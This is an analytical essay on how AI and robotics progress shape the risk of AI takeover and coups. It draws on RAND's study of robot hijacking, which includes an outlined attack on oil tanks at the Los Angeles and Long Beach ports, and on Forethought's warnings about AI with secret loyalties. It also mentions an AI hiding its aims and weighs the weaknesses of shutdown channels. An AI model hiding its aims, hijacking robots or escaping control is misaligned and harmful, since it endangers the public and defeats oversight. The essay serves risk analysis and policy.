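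The country with the best AI would not necessarily win such a race. If its rival started with ten times as many suitable factories and robots, the country with the best AI would have to double its own stock over three more times than its rival did to catch up. Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoid robots, so China could gain a great deal from an industrial explosion even if American companies reached AGI first.

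### When both advance together

If robots improve at the same pace as AI, there may be no period in which a superhuman AI has to wait for robots that can do physical work. People would lose their leverage gradually. A warehouse might replace its packers one year and its mechanics three years later, and each change would look like an ordinary business decision. By the time anyone proposed a general strike against AI, the workers might no longer be essential.

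The advantage is that people would see moderately capable AI in moderately capable robots first. Robots would injure people, hackers would take control of some robots, and regulators could learn from these incidents. An AI that was bad at hiding its aims might also try something alarming while people could still stop it. None of this would help much if companies just patched each fault and carried on.

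Countries with both strong AI and strong manufacturing would gain power. An opinion article in China-US Focus argues that whoever controls the design and production of humanoids will gain great economic and political power. According to the article, the competitors will be production networks that span several countries, although political rivalry could split them into separate supply chains. In such a network, a supplier of motors or magnets would have some power to refuse to supply parts, which it would lose if the chains separated.

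### Does delay add danger?

An AI developed later would have more robots to take over, as Yudkowsky and Soares warned on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If production of humanoid robots doubled every year from 60,000 in 2026, and each robot lasted three years, about 420,000 would be in use in 2028, 6.7 million in 2032 and 108 million in 2036.

An AI that arrived in 2032 would then find 16 times as many robots as one that arrived in 2028. But the earlier AI could have robots built too, and with a doubling time of one year, it would take four years to get from 420,000 robots to 6.7 million. The larger fleet would save the later AI about four years, during which it would have needed a great deal of help from people. If an industrial explosion doubled the number of robots faster than once a year, the existing robots would matter less.

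Counting robots also leaves out what people could do with the extra time, such as learning to make AI trustworthy, or at least to make robots that are hard to hijack. A hostile AI would also have to find weaknesses in products from many companies. Delay makes the world more dangerous only if the number of vulnerable robots grows faster than people's ability to control AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that delay has a downside, but this doesn't show that an earlier superintelligence would be safer.

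### RAND's study of robot hijacking

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and an onboard AGI. This combination is dangerous because each part removes a limit. A robot vacuum cleaner can't pick up a weapon, and a factory arm can't leave its station. A robot with both mobility and skilled hands could do much of what a human intruder could do, and with an AGI on board it could keep going after someone cut its connection.

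The researchers compare such robots to an insider threat, an attacker who already has legitimate access. In their most detailed example, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Self-driving cars block the roads to stop emergency services, and automated locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the danger area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping.

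An attack like this would be a catastrophe, but it would not by itself give an AI lasting control. The risk of takeover would be greater if robots did most repair work because, as Vermeer and colleagues point out, too few trained people might be left to restore the damaged infrastructure. A society could then be unable to switch off its robots even after learning that they were dangerous. When AI is far ahead of robotics, its dependence on people for physical work protects them, but widespread robots would make people the dependent ones.

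The study recommends starting with safe design, then adding security rules, and using legal bans only for the most dangerous combinations. Its examples of possible rules date from September 2025, before general models could control robot arms well, and some now look harder to apply:

| Possible rule | What it would prevent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | A general AI choosing harmful actions | General models are becoming useful as controllers |
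| No AGI building controllers without human approval | An AI reprogramming robots | Coding agents already write robot programs |
| Wireless signals only from authorised sources | Hijacking during work | Many robot models run on distant servers |
| Software updates only by cable at approved chargers | A sudden mass update | A corrupted official update could still spread |
| Limits on speed, movement and force | Injuries and damage | Heavy work needs strong machines |
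| Receivers for safe-shutdown and keep-away signals | Robots entering dangerous areas | Attackers could try to disable or misuse them |

Limits on onboard computing also offer less protection than they seemed to in 2025. A robot with a modest chip can still follow commands from an AGI in a data centre, so the limit helps only if people can cut the connection. The two measures work best together, when a robot can't run an AGI itself and people can disconnect it from one running elsewhere.

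The most reliable option may be to give robots only the abilities their jobs require, a principle Vermeer and colleagues take from computer security. A robot built without a hand can't use one, even if its software is hijacked. If Lee is right that simple, specialised robots will outcompete humanoids, the market would limit robots' abilities to some extent even without regulation.

The researchers accept that safety will have an economic cost where general-purpose robots are more profitable. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, because companies could follow the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose, and inspectors would have a huge number of machines to check. They advise governments to create institutions to enforce the rules before robots spread, while designs are still cheap to change.

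Robot makers would gain unusual power in this world because every customer would depend on their updates. The study warns that Chinese dominance of the industry could expose the United States to spying and sabotage, and the American import rule of July 2026 responds to that fear. But buying from an American company would not protect anyone from an AI that had taken control of the company's update system.

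### If both are slow

People would keep the most control if AI and robotics both advanced slowly. They could refuse to work for a dangerous AI, and they would have decades to study weaker systems. Power would shift between countries and companies at roughly its usual pace. The danger would still grow as the technologies matured.

The forecasts of November 2026 make slow progress in AI look unlikely unless governments or companies deliberately slow it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would like the United States and China to agree on limits and to develop devices that verify how each country uses its AI chips. Such a deal would not automatically cover robots. If AI development paused for five years while the number of humanoid robots doubled annually, there would be 32 times as many robots when AI development resumed.

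A pause in AI could therefore mean that robots become widespread before advanced AI arrives, instead of after. The pause might still be worthwhile, because five years is a long time for safety research. But governments would get more from it if they also required robots to be secure and kept enough trained people to run power stations and other essential services by hand.

### Rulers who no longer need people

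Robots could also help a small group seize power using AI that obeys them perfectly. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders, but Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that advanced AI could replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person. Forethought is most concerned about drones and robots that replace soldiers.

The size of the gap affects who can still refuse to cooperate with a ruler. If AI is far ahead of robotics, a ruler could use it to replace analysts, censors and planners, but would still need people to make arrests and repair power lines. Those people might refuse to fire on a crowd or stay home from work, as soldiers and workers have done in past revolutions.

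A ruler could weaken this restraint without a complete robot workforce. Armed drones don't need dexterous hands, and Kokotajlo says Ukraine already makes several million drones a year. Armed drones could let a ruler terrorise a population with far fewer soldiers, long before robots could run the economy. Workers could still strike, but the threat of drones would make strikes much harder to organise. Soldiers may therefore lose their leverage over a ruler years before electricians do.

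Forethought also warns that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or that a few people could get exclusive access to the most dangerous systems. Armed forces might be cautious about autonomous weapons in peacetime, but competition with a rival could push them to adopt such weapons without adequate safeguards. Designers could program military robots to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to, but whoever controlled the software updates could remove that refusal.

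Some protections against a hostile AI would make this danger worse. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could have a secure channel that lets an authorised person or agency direct them away from danger or shut them down. If a single office could command every robot in the country, anyone who captured that office would have an army. Dividing the authority among several bodies, and allowing most of them to stop robots but not direct them, would reduce that risk, but it would also slow the response if an AI took control of the robots.
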